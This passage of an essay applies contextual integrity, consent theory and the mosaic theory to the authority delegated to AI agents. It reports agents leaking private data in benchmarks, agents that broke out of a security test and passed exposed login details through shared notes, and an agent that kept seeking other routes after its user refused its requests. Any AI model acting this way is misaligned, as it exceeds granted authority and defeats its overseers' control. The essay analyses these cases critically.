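| 2 | chatbot to survivor | draft answers that mention hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break | the survivor asked for help with the form |
| 3 | survivor to insurer | the same answers | the survivor is applying for insurance |

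In step 2 the chatbot only gives the survivor's own information back to them, and in step 3 the survivor chooses to send it. The norm is broken between the first row and the last, because a fear someone confides for support shouldn't raise their insurance premium.

This is why, of KC and colleagues' three conditions for compositional harm, only the third, which covers the whole chain, refers to the norms of the original setting. The other two require only that each step be lawful and necessary.

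Each official review covers only one step. The chatbot company must assess whether its memory store is secure, and the insurer must assess whether its software is accurate and unbiased given the answers it receives. European law doesn't treat the two companies as jointly responsible, since they have no common purpose. A survivor who contests the premium will find that it is based on words the survivor submitted.

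One objection is that step 3 may be unlawful, if the law that protects cancer survivors also covers indirect hints of a past illness. KC and colleagues reply that the insurer would then have broken the law without knowing it, and that only someone who reconstructed the whole chain would find out. This reply is stronger on detection than on prevention, because every step is necessary and blocking any one of them prevents the harm. A rule that insurers' software must ignore such hints would prevent it without anyone tracing where the hints came from. KC and colleagues would break the chain earlier, with a memory that records the setting in which someone shared a fact and checks each later use against it.

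### Whether agents keep to the norms

Computer-using agents, which operate ordinary apps on a person's behalf, often see information from several settings at once. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 of them on 117 everyday requests, such as sending a colleague the office supplies list. The agent could see a workspace with a messenger, a calendar, a to-do list and three other apps. Each scenario listed items the message had to include and items it had to leave out, and both were in plain view.

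On average, the agents leaked at least one forbidden item in 67.9% of scenarios, and 12 of the 15 leaked in more than half. How well an agent did the task did not predict how often it leaked. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything required in 96.6% of scenarios and leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 included everything required in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. GPT-5.4 also had a low leak rate, 18.8%, partly because it refused 41.9% of the requests.

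These figures exaggerate how often agents leak in ordinary use. Goel and Gurevych used software to search for scenarios that led other agents to leak, and they recommend reading the results as a ranking. Newer models have also replaced most of the ones they tested. However, the two Claude models they ran on live app screens did no better there than when reading the workspace as text. Opus leaked in 6 of the 14 live runs in which it produced a message (43%), compared with 14% of the scenarios it attempted in text.

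Some of the verdicts also depend on a debatable norm. In one run, the user asked Opus to check the to-do list and send someone called Nora a status update with the remaining items. Nothing on the list was ticked off, so Opus sent all twelve items, including the vet and the dry-cleaner. Opus followed the request literally, and this was a mistake only if "status update" means something narrower, as most people would probably say it does.

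A simple instruction to first name the recipient and the norms for that recipient reduced leaks in three of the models from 51.7% of attempted scenarios to 16.2%. It also raised the share of messages with everything required from 63.2% to 86.3%. The failures therefore seem to come more from agents not considering the setting than from being unable to judge it.

*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer work, using 986 sequences of about six tasks each in which new emails and notes kept arriving. Depending on the model, agents kept to the norms in 68.1% to 89.5% of single tasks, but in only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences. Because one leak fails the whole sequence, this drop mostly reflects the accumulation of faults that a reviewer could find in a single task, rather than compositional harm. An agent that independently passes each task 89.5% of the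 time would pass six in a row about 51% of the time (0.895⁶), and one at 68.1% would do so about 10% of the time.

Some leaks do depend on combining information. Staab and colleagues describe agents that leave out a secret but reveal enough for a particular recipient to deduce it. Their remedy makes the agent predict, before it acts, what each recipient already knows and could infer. This raised the share of clean sequences by 22 to 55 percentage points, whereas a basic privacy instruction changed the pass rate for single tasks by at most 3.2 points. The basic instruction had a much smaller effect than Goel and Gurevych's instructions, perhaps because Goel and Gurevych used more specific instructions and shorter tasks.

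### The same questions about a grant

Both tests measure what agents disclose. A test of authority could use the same workspaces but replace the lists of information with lists of actions that an agent must and must not take. Someone would first have to describe the norms for those actions, and Nissenbaum's parameters offer a way to do it. Adapted to authority, the parameters are who grants the authority, who acts on it, whom the decision affects, what kind of decision it is, and on what condition the agent may make it. The condition, which replaces the transmission principle, might be that the agent asks first or that the owner can reverse the result.

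The catering firm's first grant of authority let the agent sort the mail, which includes letters from job applicants. Its sixth let the agent rank those applicants.

| | Sorting the mail | Ranking applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants | the owner | the owner |
| Who acts | the agent | the same agent |
| Who is affected | anyone who writes to the firm | people who want a job |
| Kind of decision | what the owner reads first | whom the owner interviews |
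| Condition | the owner reads everything in the end | the owner reads only the top three |

The first two rows don't change, which may be why the sixth grant felt to the owner like a small extension of the first. The other three do, and the last is probably the most important, because a bad ranking ends someone's application, while a bad decision about the mail causes a delay of a day or two.

The sixth grant also changes what the first one lets the agent do. Suppose the agent ranks an applicant fourth after overlooking their five years in a hotel kitchen, and the applicant writes to point this out. The agent sorts that letter too, and puts it under "later". When the owner first let the agent sort the mail, a delayed letter was a nuisance. Now that applicants use the mail to appeal against the agent's rankings, sorting it also gives the agent control over those appeals, which the owner never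 granted.

The information in the letters raises a separate problem. If an applicant asks to move an interview because of a hospital appointment, an agent that marks the applicant down for it breaks an ordinary norm about information. A filter that hides medical details from the ranking would fix that, but the agent would still be in charge of the complaints. Someone who asked only the questions about information would miss this second fault, so the questions about authority are needed too.

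*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) already extends contextual integrity in this direction. It proposes digital credentials that tell a website which agent it is dealing with, whom the agent represents and what it may do. It also suggests that contextual integrity can help decide which decisions an agent may make alone and when a person needs to step in. An assistant could have one credential for work and another for personal life, so that a service can, for example, refuse to let it use work documents to fill in a personal form.

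The suggestion is brief, and its example is still about information crossing a boundary. That boundary is also too wide for the catering firm, where the mail and the hiring both count as work, so the owner would need a separate credential for hiring.

In another of their examples, the second row of the table changes. A doctor's AI agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's credentials, which give it access to every record. One record is a specialist's video assessment, which the agent can't process because it only reads text. It makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. The access rights were suitable for a doctor, who could have watched the video, but not for the agent.

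Information and authority sometimes leave their setting together, as when a password leaks, because knowing the password gives access. KC and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents had left notes in shared storage. Agents working on other tasks found the notes and used the storage to pass on exposed login details, although nobody had designed or authorised this exchange.

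Nissenbaum's problem with mouse clicks also has a close parallel in AI authority. A computer-using agent needs permission to click, and the same click can archive a newsletter or reject an applicant. Because a click could carry out any kind of decision, the agent's owner can't usefully grant or refuse authority at the level of clicks. The same problem arises when users approve any Python command for a coding agent. The owner has to describe the permission in terms that mean something at the firm, such as "archive newsletters".

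Authority is in one respect easier to keep in its setting than data, because an owner can write conditions on its use into the grant, for instance by telling the agent to pass on applicants' letters unsorted. The norms for data mostly come from custom. But the owner can't waive every norm. Applicants expect fair consideration whether or not the owner cares about it, just as a patient's privacy doesn't depend only on what the doctor and the insurer agree.

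### Walzer's spheres and the power of technology companies

Contextual integrity also draws on an older theory of power, which gives a stronger reason to apply it to authority. Nissenbaum built it partly on *Spheres of Justice* (1983), in which the political philosopher Michael Walzer asks when inequality is unjust. As *Sphere transgressions* (Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon, 2024) explains, Walzer holds that each sphere of life has its own goods and its own principle for distributing them. Medical care should go to those who need it, jobs to those who merit them, and ordinary goods to those who buy them. Some people can justly end up with more money than others through free exchange, but the inequality becomes unjust when the money also buys them political power or better medical care.

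Walzer calls a good "dominant" when having it lets people command goods in other spheres, and he calls the result tyranny. In her 2004 article, Nissenbaum also uses the word "tyranny" for surveillance that violates contextual integrity. But Stevens and colleagues point out that she mainly uses Walzer to follow data from one sphere to another. They follow the companies instead, and argue that digital expertise has become a dominant good.

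The clearest case is in *Blind-sided by privacy?* (Sharon, 2020). In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google announced software that would let phones warn people who had been near an infected person. It didn't record location, gave each phone a random number that changed every 10 to 20 minutes, and kept the data on people's phones rather than in a central database. Some of the world's leading privacy experts praised the software.

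Some public health officials wanted a central database, which would have let them check the data and send fewer false alarms. The phones used Bluetooth, a radio signal that can pass through walls and reach up to 30 metres, so many of the "contacts" had never been at risk. A Latvian official described running into "a Silicon Valley-built brick wall", and when France asked the companies for a way to make its centralised system work, they refused.

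Even if every flow of information in the companies' design was proper, two companies still decided a question of public health for several elected governments. They had earned their position by making good phones and software, and that position gave them power over health policy, where they had neither medical expertise nor a mandate from voters. Sharon, who doesn't accuse them of misusing data, warns of "the accumulation of decision-making power across multiple spheres", which is very close to the meaning of accumulated authority. Good privacy protection can even make this easier, according to Stevens and colleagues, because a company that complies with privacy law meets less resistance when it enters a new sector. Their university, Radboud, has run a website since 2022 that tracks nine technology corporations across sectors of society.

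The premise is therefore that an advantage in one setting becomes power in another, which can happen without any secrets or data. At the catering firm, if the owner let the agent rank applicants because it had sorted the mail so well, its clerical skill became power over who gets a job. The owner should have asked for evidence that the agent could judge cooks. Modern AI models are good at many things, so it may well be able to, but sorting mail quickly doesn't show that it can.

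The match isn't perfect. Walzer worries about people who use one good to gain others, but the agent gains nothing from ranking applicants, and the owner can take the task away. Sharon's argument applies more directly to a developer whose agents sort mail, rank applicants and write reports at thousands of firms, and also work in hospitals and schools.

Critics could also defend what Apple and Google did. A central record of who met whom is a dangerous thing for a government to have, and the companies may have protected people from it. Sharon would presumably reply that elected governments should make that choice even if they sometimes make it badly. Stevens and colleagues accept that governments often invite the companies in, and that digital technology may be less a separate sphere than a part of all the others. The second point weakens their framework more, because if digital skill is now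 part of medicine, a company that has it isn't clearly an outsider, and its status has to be argued case by case.

### Norms that are outdated, disputed or missing

Nissenbaum admits that her theory, before the evaluation steps, is "inherently conservative", because it treats every departure from established practice as suspect. A version for authority would be conservative in the same way. If the catering firm has always hired friends of the staff, an agent that ranks applicants by skill breaks that norm, although most people would call the change an improvement.

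Nissenbaum answers that defenders of a new practice can overcome the presumption against it by showing that it is morally better, judged largely by the purposes of the setting. Ranking by skill would probably pass, since the firm hires people to cook well. But people disagree about purposes. Nissenbaum notes that even in health care they dispute whether prevention matters more than cure. An owner who thinks a kitchen mostly needs people who get on with each other could defend hiring friends, and the theory offers no way to settle the argument. Such difficulties may get too little attention. *The danger of contextual integrity* reports that a review of scientists who discuss the theory found no dissenters.

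AI agents create the opposite problem when they work where there are no settled norms. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on three days of discussion among thirty experts in Valencia in March 2026. An agent may turn one instruction into actions across many services, so it can be hard to identify the relevant settings and norms in advance. Some participants wanted to discard contextual integrity and start again. Others thought its basic idea was sound but people would have to apply it differently to agents. Both groups agreed that new theory is necessary.

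The objection is strongest for questions that only agents raise. There is no custom about whether the firm's agent and the mill's agent may agree on a price while both owners are asleep, or how much an agent may remember from one task to the next. But agents do much of their work in settings such as hiring, medicine and banking, which already have norms about who may decide what. Those norms still apply when software makes the decision. In terms of the authority table, the norms about the kind of decision and the people it affects mostly exist, but those about who may act and on what condition are often missing.

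Nissenbaum's later steps can still help where there is no established norm to compare with. The owners can ask what bargaining over flour is for, and whether an overnight deal between agents serves that purpose and treats both sides fairly. They will be less sure of the answer than if they had such a norm.

Jenkins and colleagues also point out that agents help shape the norms around them, and that people may give up a good deal of autonomy too gradually to notice. The theory's conservatism could then favour the agents. If catering firms let agents rank applicants for ten years, that becomes the established practice, and an owner who wants to read every application personally departs from it. A firm can reduce this risk by recording how it made each kind of decision before giving the agent any authority, and comparing later grants of authority with that record instead of with last year's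 practice.

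## Whether people can manage a growing total one choice at a time

A record of how the catering firm used to make decisions shows its owner how much has changed, but the owner still has to decide on each new grant of authority separately. Under most privacy law, people manage their data the same way, an approach Solove (2013) calls privacy self-management in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*. The law gives people rights to learn what a company does with their data and to agree or refuse, but it mostly takes no position on whether the practice is good. Solove considers these rights necessary but doubts that they give people meaningful control, because the harms build up across many decisions and people face each decision in isolation.

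### What a careful person still can't work out

People struggle to manage their privacy one choice at a time partly because human judgment is limited. Most people don't read privacy notices. Those who do often don't understand them or lack the expertise to judge the consequences, and the way a company presents a choice can sway anyone. In one survey Solove cites, 75% of people wrongly thought a website with a privacy policy couldn't share their information with other companies. Shorter notices don't help much, because a notice simple enough to read leaves out most of what people need to know.

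Solove's more important claim is that even well-informed, rational people would fail, partly because there are too many companies to deal with. He compares consumers to a student whose five or six teachers each assign a reasonable amount of reading for the same evening. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that reading the privacy policy of every website they visited would cost Americans $781 billion a year in lost time. Even people who did this would miss the companies they have never heard of, such as most data brokers.

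Disclosed facts can also cause harm when they are combined later. Solove imagines a person who gives away 50,000 facts over ten years without being harmed. The next fact is as dull as the rest, but a newly invented algorithm combines it with some of the old ones and derives something damaging. No notice could have warned this person, because the algorithm didn't exist when they gave away most of the facts.

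Even harms that people can foresee are hard to weigh one at a time. Solove compares most privacy violations to bee stings: a single sting is trivial, but hundreds can kill. A shopper who asks only whether one more small loss of privacy is worth a discount will usually say yes. A shopper who kept count of those losses could stop in time, so this problem is easier than that of the 50,001st fact, which counting would not reveal.

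Solove's rational person knows what companies do with personal data now but not what they will do with it later. A driver also can't foresee a crash, but can buy insurance at a sensible price because insurers know roughly how often drivers crash. Nobody has comparable figures for how often disclosing a 50,001st fact leads to harm, so even a good statistician couldn't price that risk.

Schneier (2013) quoted Solove's argument in a security blog post, *The Problems with Managing Privacy by Asking and Giving Consent*. One reader objected that people needn't make every choice themselves, because they can leave most choices to an organisation they trust, as users of ad blockers do when they pick a filter list. This would greatly reduce the number of choices each person has to make, though the people who maintain a filter list can't foresee new algorithms either. And if the trusted party is an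 AI agent, the person has dealt with too many requests for data by making another grant of authority.

The catering firm's owner can easily keep track of seven grants. The fifth, which let the agent add suppliers, resembles the 50,001st fact because it did harm only in combination with an earlier permission, but the owner could have foreseen that. A model upgrade is a closer parallel. When a developer replaces the model behind an agent, the permissions stay the same but the agent may be able to do much more with them, and the owner can't have considered that when granting them.

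### How each step makes the next seem normal

The consumers Solove describes lack information about the total. In *Privacy Nicks*, Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024) describe people whose standard of judgment changes as the total grows. A "nick" is a use of technology, such as a doorbell camera, that exposes people a little more but carries little risk of immediate harm. A "chop" carries a serious and immediate risk. Lawmakers mostly target chops, while nicks get people used to being watched. Because American law judges a privacy violation largely by what people expect, the legal limit loosens too, and *Privacy Nicks* argues that "there is no rule to stop us from tolerating everything."

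The mechanism can operate whenever a person compares each step only with the last one. Suppose the catering firm's owner would refuse to raise the agent's $500 payment limit by more than 25% at once, but accepts a 20% rise whenever the agent asks. After eight such rises, the limit is about $2,150. An owner who compared every request with the original $500 would have refused the second, because it would raise the limit to $720, 44% more than the original.

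Hartzog and colleagues admit that slippery-slope arguments are often fallacious. An obvious alternative to their explanation is that the owner raised the limit because the agent had paid two thousand invoices without a mistake. In that case, the owner has better evidence and hasn't lowered the standard. One test is whether the owner would give a new agent with the same record a $2,150 limit today. If not, habit probably explains part of the increase.

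Another objection is that the law can adapt to limit the growth. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that when a new tool gives the police more power, courts tighten the rules to restore the old balance. Hartzog and colleagues reply that courts can't restore that balance while they measure it by expectations that have already shifted. The law of agency has a similar weakness, since a principal who has tolerated something may thereby have authorised it. The Kentucky church did this when it let its painter bring his brother along. An owner can at least tell the agent in writing that silence doesn't count as permission.

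### When other people's choices settle the matter

A person could keep perfect track of their own disclosures and still be exposed by other people's. In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) describe how the American retailer Target tried to identify its pregnant customers. Some had told the company by signing up for its baby shower registry. Target's analysts worked out what these women bought that others didn't, then looked for the same pattern in everyone else's purchases. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because a few people who consent make the choice for all the others. Refusing to disclose protects a person less as the group that consents becomes more representative.

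Even people who choose rationally can end up worse off because of what others disclose. Suppose a shop offers its 1,000 customers $5 each to answer questions about their health. Fifty don't mind and accept. From their answers and purchases, the shop learns to predict the health of the other 950, each of whom would have paid $20 to keep it private. Since the shop can now predict it anyway, they take the $5 too. All 1,000 customers have agreed and each made the best choice available, yet 950 of them are $15 worse off than if the shop had never asked. In practice, a prediction is usually less accurate than an answer, so refusing would still protect some privacy.

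This argument doesn't carry over directly to authority. If a bakery lets an agent pay its bills, the agent gains no power over the account of the catering firm next door, though the bakery's data might well reveal something about similar firms. In a weaker version of the argument, some users' choices affect others through default settings. Anthropic made auto mode, in which a second model reviews the coding agent's actions, the default on most plans. It cited its users' high approval rate as a sign that checking had become a habit. The few users who read every request also got the new default, although they can switch it off.

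Other people's grants can also remove a choice by making it unprofitable to offer. If most of the flour mill's customers let agents place their orders, the mill may stop taking orders by phone. The economist Alfred Kahn called this pattern the "tyranny of small decisions" in 1966, using the example of the loss of passenger trains to Ithaca, New York. Travellers usually preferred to drive, fly or take the bus, and relied on the train when bad weather stopped everything else. Each decision not to take the train was sensible, but together these decisions deprived the railway of the income it needed to keep the trains running. Nobody asked the travellers whether they would pay a little to keep the service, and Kahn thought they might well have said yes.

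Kahn's travellers never faced the large decision of whether to keep the train, so they could have lost it without being ignorant or biased. The owner of the catering firm might never face the large decision either. Suppose a freelance bookkeeper fills in whenever the agent is out of service. Every month the agent does more of the books and the bookkeeper gets less work, until she takes a job elsewhere. The owner never decided to do without her, but could have kept her available by paying a small retainer, whereas no single traveller could have saved the train. Kahn's argument is therefore stronger for a whole industry, where the last freelance bookkeepers may leave the trade whatever one firm does.

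### The case for trusting people's choices

Many people get something they want from these exchanges. Free websites depend largely on advertising that uses personal data, and some customers like recommendations that fit their tastes. Agents can bring large gains. Anthropic reports that, among business customers that adopted auto mode, people who use it complete about 25% more code changes than other users, though keener programmers may have been quicker to switch it on.

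People's behaviour may also be a better guide to their preferences than their statements. *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) reviews the evidence for this view. In a German experiment, two online shops sold the same DVDs. One charged a euro less but asked for the buyer's monthly income and full date of birth, while the other asked for a favourite colour and a year of birth. Nearly everyone chose the cheaper shop, although 95% said they were interested in protecting their data. In an American study, people rated the automatic scanning of Gmail messages 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness, yet only about 35% would pay to avoid it. Among those willing to pay, the median offer was $15 a year.

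Solove replies that such choices show how people judge one risk in one setting, not how much they value privacy in general. Buyers who reveal their income to a DVD shop haven't agreed to let the shop publish it. He also thinks giving up on privacy settings is a reasonable response to a task nobody could finish. Behaviour can also hide what people prefer. The invented shop's records show all 1,000 people selling their health data for $5, although 950 of them wish the offer had never existed.

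Even so, deciding for people is hard. Solove gives the example of a woman with bulimia who wants to write openly about her illness because it helps her and may help others, even though future employers might read it. A law that stopped her would limit her freedom in the name of protecting it. The law also lets people take other risks, such as smoking, playing football and working in coal mines. Solove calls this problem the consent dilemma. Consent often gives people little real control, but overriding it is paternalistic and takes away the control they do have.

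Stricter forms of consent don't resolve the dilemma. European law requires people to agree actively, and separately for each purpose. In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) argues that so many requests cause "consent fatigue", and people give each one less thought. He would keep consent but let it authorise only limited uses under close supervision.

The dilemma is milder for an agent's owner. Limiting what one firm's agent may do overnight doesn't silence anyone, and owners can impose the limit on themselves. But a law that required human approval for every invoice might well produce the same fatigue.

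### How closely people check an agent's requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines "approval fatigue" as people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying attention. One way to test for it is to include requests that people should reject. According to Hyrax's *Claude Code auto mode default August 14*, Anthropic's testers saw 1,053 dangerous commands and blocked 143, or 13.6%. An automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests, while the checker's rate stayed flat.

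The fall from 17% to 5% fits Solove's account of consent fatigue. But people who had seen hardly any requests still let five out of six dangerous commands through, so most of the failure can't come from tiredness. Many requests are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py. It looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. The study found uninformative requests like this in 31 of the reports, and in 80 the user had switched approval off altogether. Something went wrong in every reported case, so the reports don't show how risky it is to switch approval off.

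Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that new Claude Code users approve everything in advance in 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by the 750th session. This could work like a privacy nick, with each uneventful session making the next one seem safer. It could also be well-founded trust. Anthropic's study, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that some users are changing a default they never liked. People who dislike the tool are also unlikely to reach 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, so many of them seem to have moved from checking each step to watching the work as a whole.

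Interviews don't settle the question. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust. It also describes a practitioner who turned down several requests, after which the agent kept trying other routes to the same goal. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had meant to set. Withholding consent loses its value here much as it did for Target's customers, because a refusal blocks only one of several ways to reach the same result.

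A natural remedy is to have people set rules in advance, when they can think about the total. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people who weren't software professionals. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another left the checking to a model, and the third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

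The group with standing rules did worst, letting through about 60% of the unrequested actions, roughly 20 percentage points more than the group asked to approve each action. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, a tempting answer because it feels careful and commits the owner to nothing. Those rules sent most decisions back to them one at a time. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, people approved 133 and only 15 ran automatically. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show exactly why this group did worst, and people may take more care with their own money than in a simulation. But the result suggests that people won't necessarily decide about the total when given the chance.

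### When people hand over personal decisions

Coding agents mostly ask about technical steps. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for people handing over more personal decisions in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude chatbot from one week in December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a second rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks:

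- the chatbot could distort the user's beliefs about reality;
- the user leaves moral judgments to it;
- the user leaves decisions or actions that depend on personal values to it.

More than 95% of the second model's ratings fell within one level of a human's.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two were rarer still. Sharma and colleagues don't classify mild handovers as a problem, and they say that deferring to an adviser or losing a skill doesn't necessarily disempower anyone. The rate of moderate or severe risk ranged from under 1% in software development to about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some of those, users asked what to say to a romantic partner, sent the chatbot's words almost unchanged and came back to ask what to say next, for fifty to a hundred exchanges.

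In about one in 5,500 conversations (0.018%), the researchers found signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some users regretted sending a message the chatbot had written and said things like "it wasn't me". The figure is probably an undercount, because most people who regret a message don't return to tell the chatbot.

The study can't show how handovers build up for one person, since privacy rules limited it to single conversations. Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated episodes compound, but they didn't measure this. The average rate can't fill the gap, because one person's risk depends on how the regretted actions are spread across users. If they were spread evenly, someone with three conversations a day would have about an 18% chance of at least one in a year. If they are concentrated in a small group of vulnerable users, most people have close to no risk and a few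 have a very high risk. The researchers found that, among conversations that users had rated, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

### What a principal can see

The consumers Solove describes mostly never find out what happened to their data, so they can't learn from their mistakes. People who delegate authority to an AI often can, because they see the results. An owner who lets an AI buy flour can see whether it arrives and check every payment on the bank statement. An owner who granted too much authority may find out within a month and withdraw it, while a person who disclosed one more fact after 50,000 others may never connect it with a rejected application. This is probably the best reason to expect people to manage grants of authority better than they manage data.

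People don't always recognise a bad result. In Sharma and colleagues' data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe risk. Someone who likes having a chatbot write their messages has a pleasant experience each time, whatever the effect on their relationship with the recipient.

Good results can also make the total harder to notice. Suppose the catering firm's owner tries to list the decisions they made over a month and finds two hundred that they only approved, such as which butter to buy, which delivery slot to take, and how to word a reply. Each approval was sensible, because thinking it over would have taken more effort than it was worth, and nearly all of them turned out well. That success made the owner more willing to approve the next one and left them with less practice at deciding for themselves. This may be the help the owner wanted, but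 as with the trains to Ithaca, nobody asked whether they wanted to hand over all two hundred decisions.

The owner also sees only the results of what the agent chose. They will notice a late delivery but not a better supplier that the agent never mentioned. If the agent's top three applicants are all decent cooks, its ranking looks fine, and the owner won't find out whether the fourth was better without interviewing that applicant.

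## How courts decide when a collection has become too much

The owner of the catering firm has no rule for telling when the agent's total authority has become too great. American judges have looked for a similar rule for police surveillance since 2010. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to conduct one. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), a "search" has included any intrusion on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. An officer who watches a car on a public street is not conducting a search, but under the mosaic theory, many such observations can together amount to one.

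### A month of a suspect's driving

The theory entered Fourth Amendment law through a drug case, as Orin Kerr explains in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). Investigators in Washington, D.C., suspected a nightclub owner, Antoine Jones, and his manager, Lawrence Maynard, of running a cocaine ring. They got a warrant that gave them ten days to install a GPS tracker, inside the District, on the car Jones drove. They installed it on the eleventh day, in Maryland. Whenever the car moved, the tracker reported its position every seven seconds, to within 50 to 100 feet. After 28 days the police had over 2,000 pages of location data, which helped connect Jones to a house that held 97 kilograms of cocaine and $850,000 in cash.

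The trial judge admitted most of this evidence because of *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which the Supreme Court let police follow a car with a radio beeper, since anyone on the road could have seen where it went. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the D.C. Circuit disagreed and overturned Jones's conviction. Judge Douglas Ginsburg reasoned that a stranger might see one of Jones's trips, but the chance that anyone would see a whole month of them was "essentially nil". He added that the whole reveals more than its parts. An observer learns little from a woman's visit to a gynaecologist, but a trip to a baby shop a few weeks later would suggest that she is pregnant. He cited the Supreme Court's ruling on FBI rap sheets as precedent.

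Neither argument leads to 28 days. If a neighbour has an even chance of seeing each trip, their chance of seeing all of them falls below 1% after seven trips, so the argument from exposure would cover a few days of driving even if the trips revealed nothing. The argument from what the trips reveal could apply after two trips or never, depending on where the person goes.

Judge David Sentelle objected that a driver's reasonable expectation of privacy on a highway is zero, and that any number of zeros add up to zero. *In Defense of the Mosaic Theory* (Rosenzweig, 2017) calls this the most trenchant reply to the theory. The objection isn't decisive, because information doesn't always add up this way. In the example of Ana's and Ben's medical tests, two facts that each carried zero bits about Ben's result revealed it completely when combined. Sentelle could still answer that the law protects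 expectations, not bits, and that nobody expects privacy on a highway however often they drive there.

When the case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. Five held that attaching the tracker was a trespass on the car, which let them avoid deciding how much tracking is too much. But five justices, including one from that majority, wrote or joined opinions close to the mosaic theory. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four, thought that people expect police to follow a car briefly but not to record its every movement for weeks, at least when investigating ordinary crimes. He didn't say when tracking becomes a search, only that the police had "surely" passed that point before four weeks. Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked whether people expect the government to combine records of their movements so that it can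 learn their beliefs and habits "more or less at will".

### Which acts to count, and for how long

Kerr, who named the theory in a 2010 blog post, thinks it has a reasonable aim, to restore the balance that new police tools upset. But until *Maynard*, courts had examined each police action separately, and he argues that they have no workable way to examine actions as a group.

Courts would first need a standard, and the opinions offer three. Ginsburg asked what a stranger might see, Alito asked what people expect of the police, and Sotomayor asked what the government can find out. Most people know little about how police investigate, so under Alito's standard judges would have to measure an expectation that hardly exists. The opinions also don't settle whether police conduct a search when they collect the records or only when they analyse them.

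Counting is just as difficult. Suppose the courts decide that seven days of tracking is a search. Kerr raises cases such as these:

- A tracker switches on for one hour a day over 28 days. Police have either 28 days of monitoring or 28 hours.
- Police track someone for five days, give up, and track the same person for three more days a few years later.
- State police track a suspect for five days, and federal agents then do so for another five.
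- Police have six days of GPS data, three days of phone records and one day of notes from an officer who followed the suspect. That could count as ten days or six.

An officer also needs to know before acting whether a warrant is necessary. Under the mosaic theory, the first six days of tracking are lawful while they happen, but the seventh may make all seven days a search. If the police continue for ten days, a court must decide whether to exclude the evidence from all ten days or only the last three, and what to do about a crime they discovered on day two. A warrant must also describe the place police will search, and a mosaic has no particular place to describe.

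Kerr argues that courts should classify each method of surveillance as always a search or never one, as the Supreme Court did in *Katz* when it held that bugging a phone booth was a search. Judges could then protect people from a new technology without deciding how many days of surveillance are too many, and legislatures could regulate the methods that courts decided were not searches.

### Attempts to find a threshold

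Rosenzweig, a former homeland security official, took up Kerr's challenge to defend the theory. He argues mainly that it is factually right. Intelligence agencies and advertisers combine data because doing so produces knowledge, and a legal rule that treats each piece separately ignores how they work. Governments have reasoned this way about their own secrets for decades.

Rosenzweig points out that the law often uses partly arbitrary lines, and he applies this to how long police can collect data. He thought one day of location data was too little to predict much, and that the line should fall no later than about three months, when software had enough data to reliably find a person's home and office. The rule would cover any method, but only when police use it to collect that much data. He found combinations of methods harder, and would count them together if the police intend to build a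 large collection.

These answers deal with some of Kerr's puzzles. But a line based on what software can predict moves whenever the software improves, so police would have to follow prediction research to know whether they need a warrant.

In 2014, Steven Bellovin and colleagues proposed a measurable threshold: police should need a warrant once the data lets a machine-learning program predict private facts with more than a chosen accuracy. Accuracy does sometimes jump suddenly as data accumulates. In a 2012 experiment by Yaniv Altshuler and colleagues, predictions of people's ethnicity from phone data barely improved for five weeks, then jumped, and jumped again after 28 weeks. Predictions of a partner's identity improved sharply after only five days.

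This answers the complaint that nobody could say why four weeks differs from four hours. The threshold depends on the fact being predicted, since five days is enough for one fact and five weeks for another. Someone still has to choose which facts matter and how accurate a prediction must be. Bellovin and colleagues also wanted the rule to allow for future programs that can extract more from the same records, which would lower the threshold by an amount nobody can measure yet.

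### Seven days of phone records

The Supreme Court did set a limit in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had ordered phone companies, without a warrant, to hand over records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. One company supplied 127 days of records, and police ordered seven days from another. The records gave his location about 101 times a day, each time to within an area of one-eighth to four square miles.

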